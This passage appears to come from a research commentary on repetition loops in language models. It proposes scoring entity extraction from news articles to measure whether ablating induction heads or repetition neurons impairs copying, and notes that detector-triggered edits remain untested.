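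The other half of their benchmark would be a better test, because the model has to extract names and other entities from news articles into a structured list, which requires the kind of copying at risk. They scored these outputs for repetition, diversity and length, but not for whether the names were right. Scoring the names before and after the first intervention would directly estimate how much it impairs this copying.

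As of October 2026, no published study appears to have combined a loop detector with the removal of induction heads or repetition neurons and then measured copying. Lazaridis and colleagues list reversible and detector-triggered edits as future work. Their detector needs three full repeats of a passage, so an edit triggered by it would act on a loop that had already had time to reinforce itself, whereas the ablation experiments so far have acted at the loop's onset.
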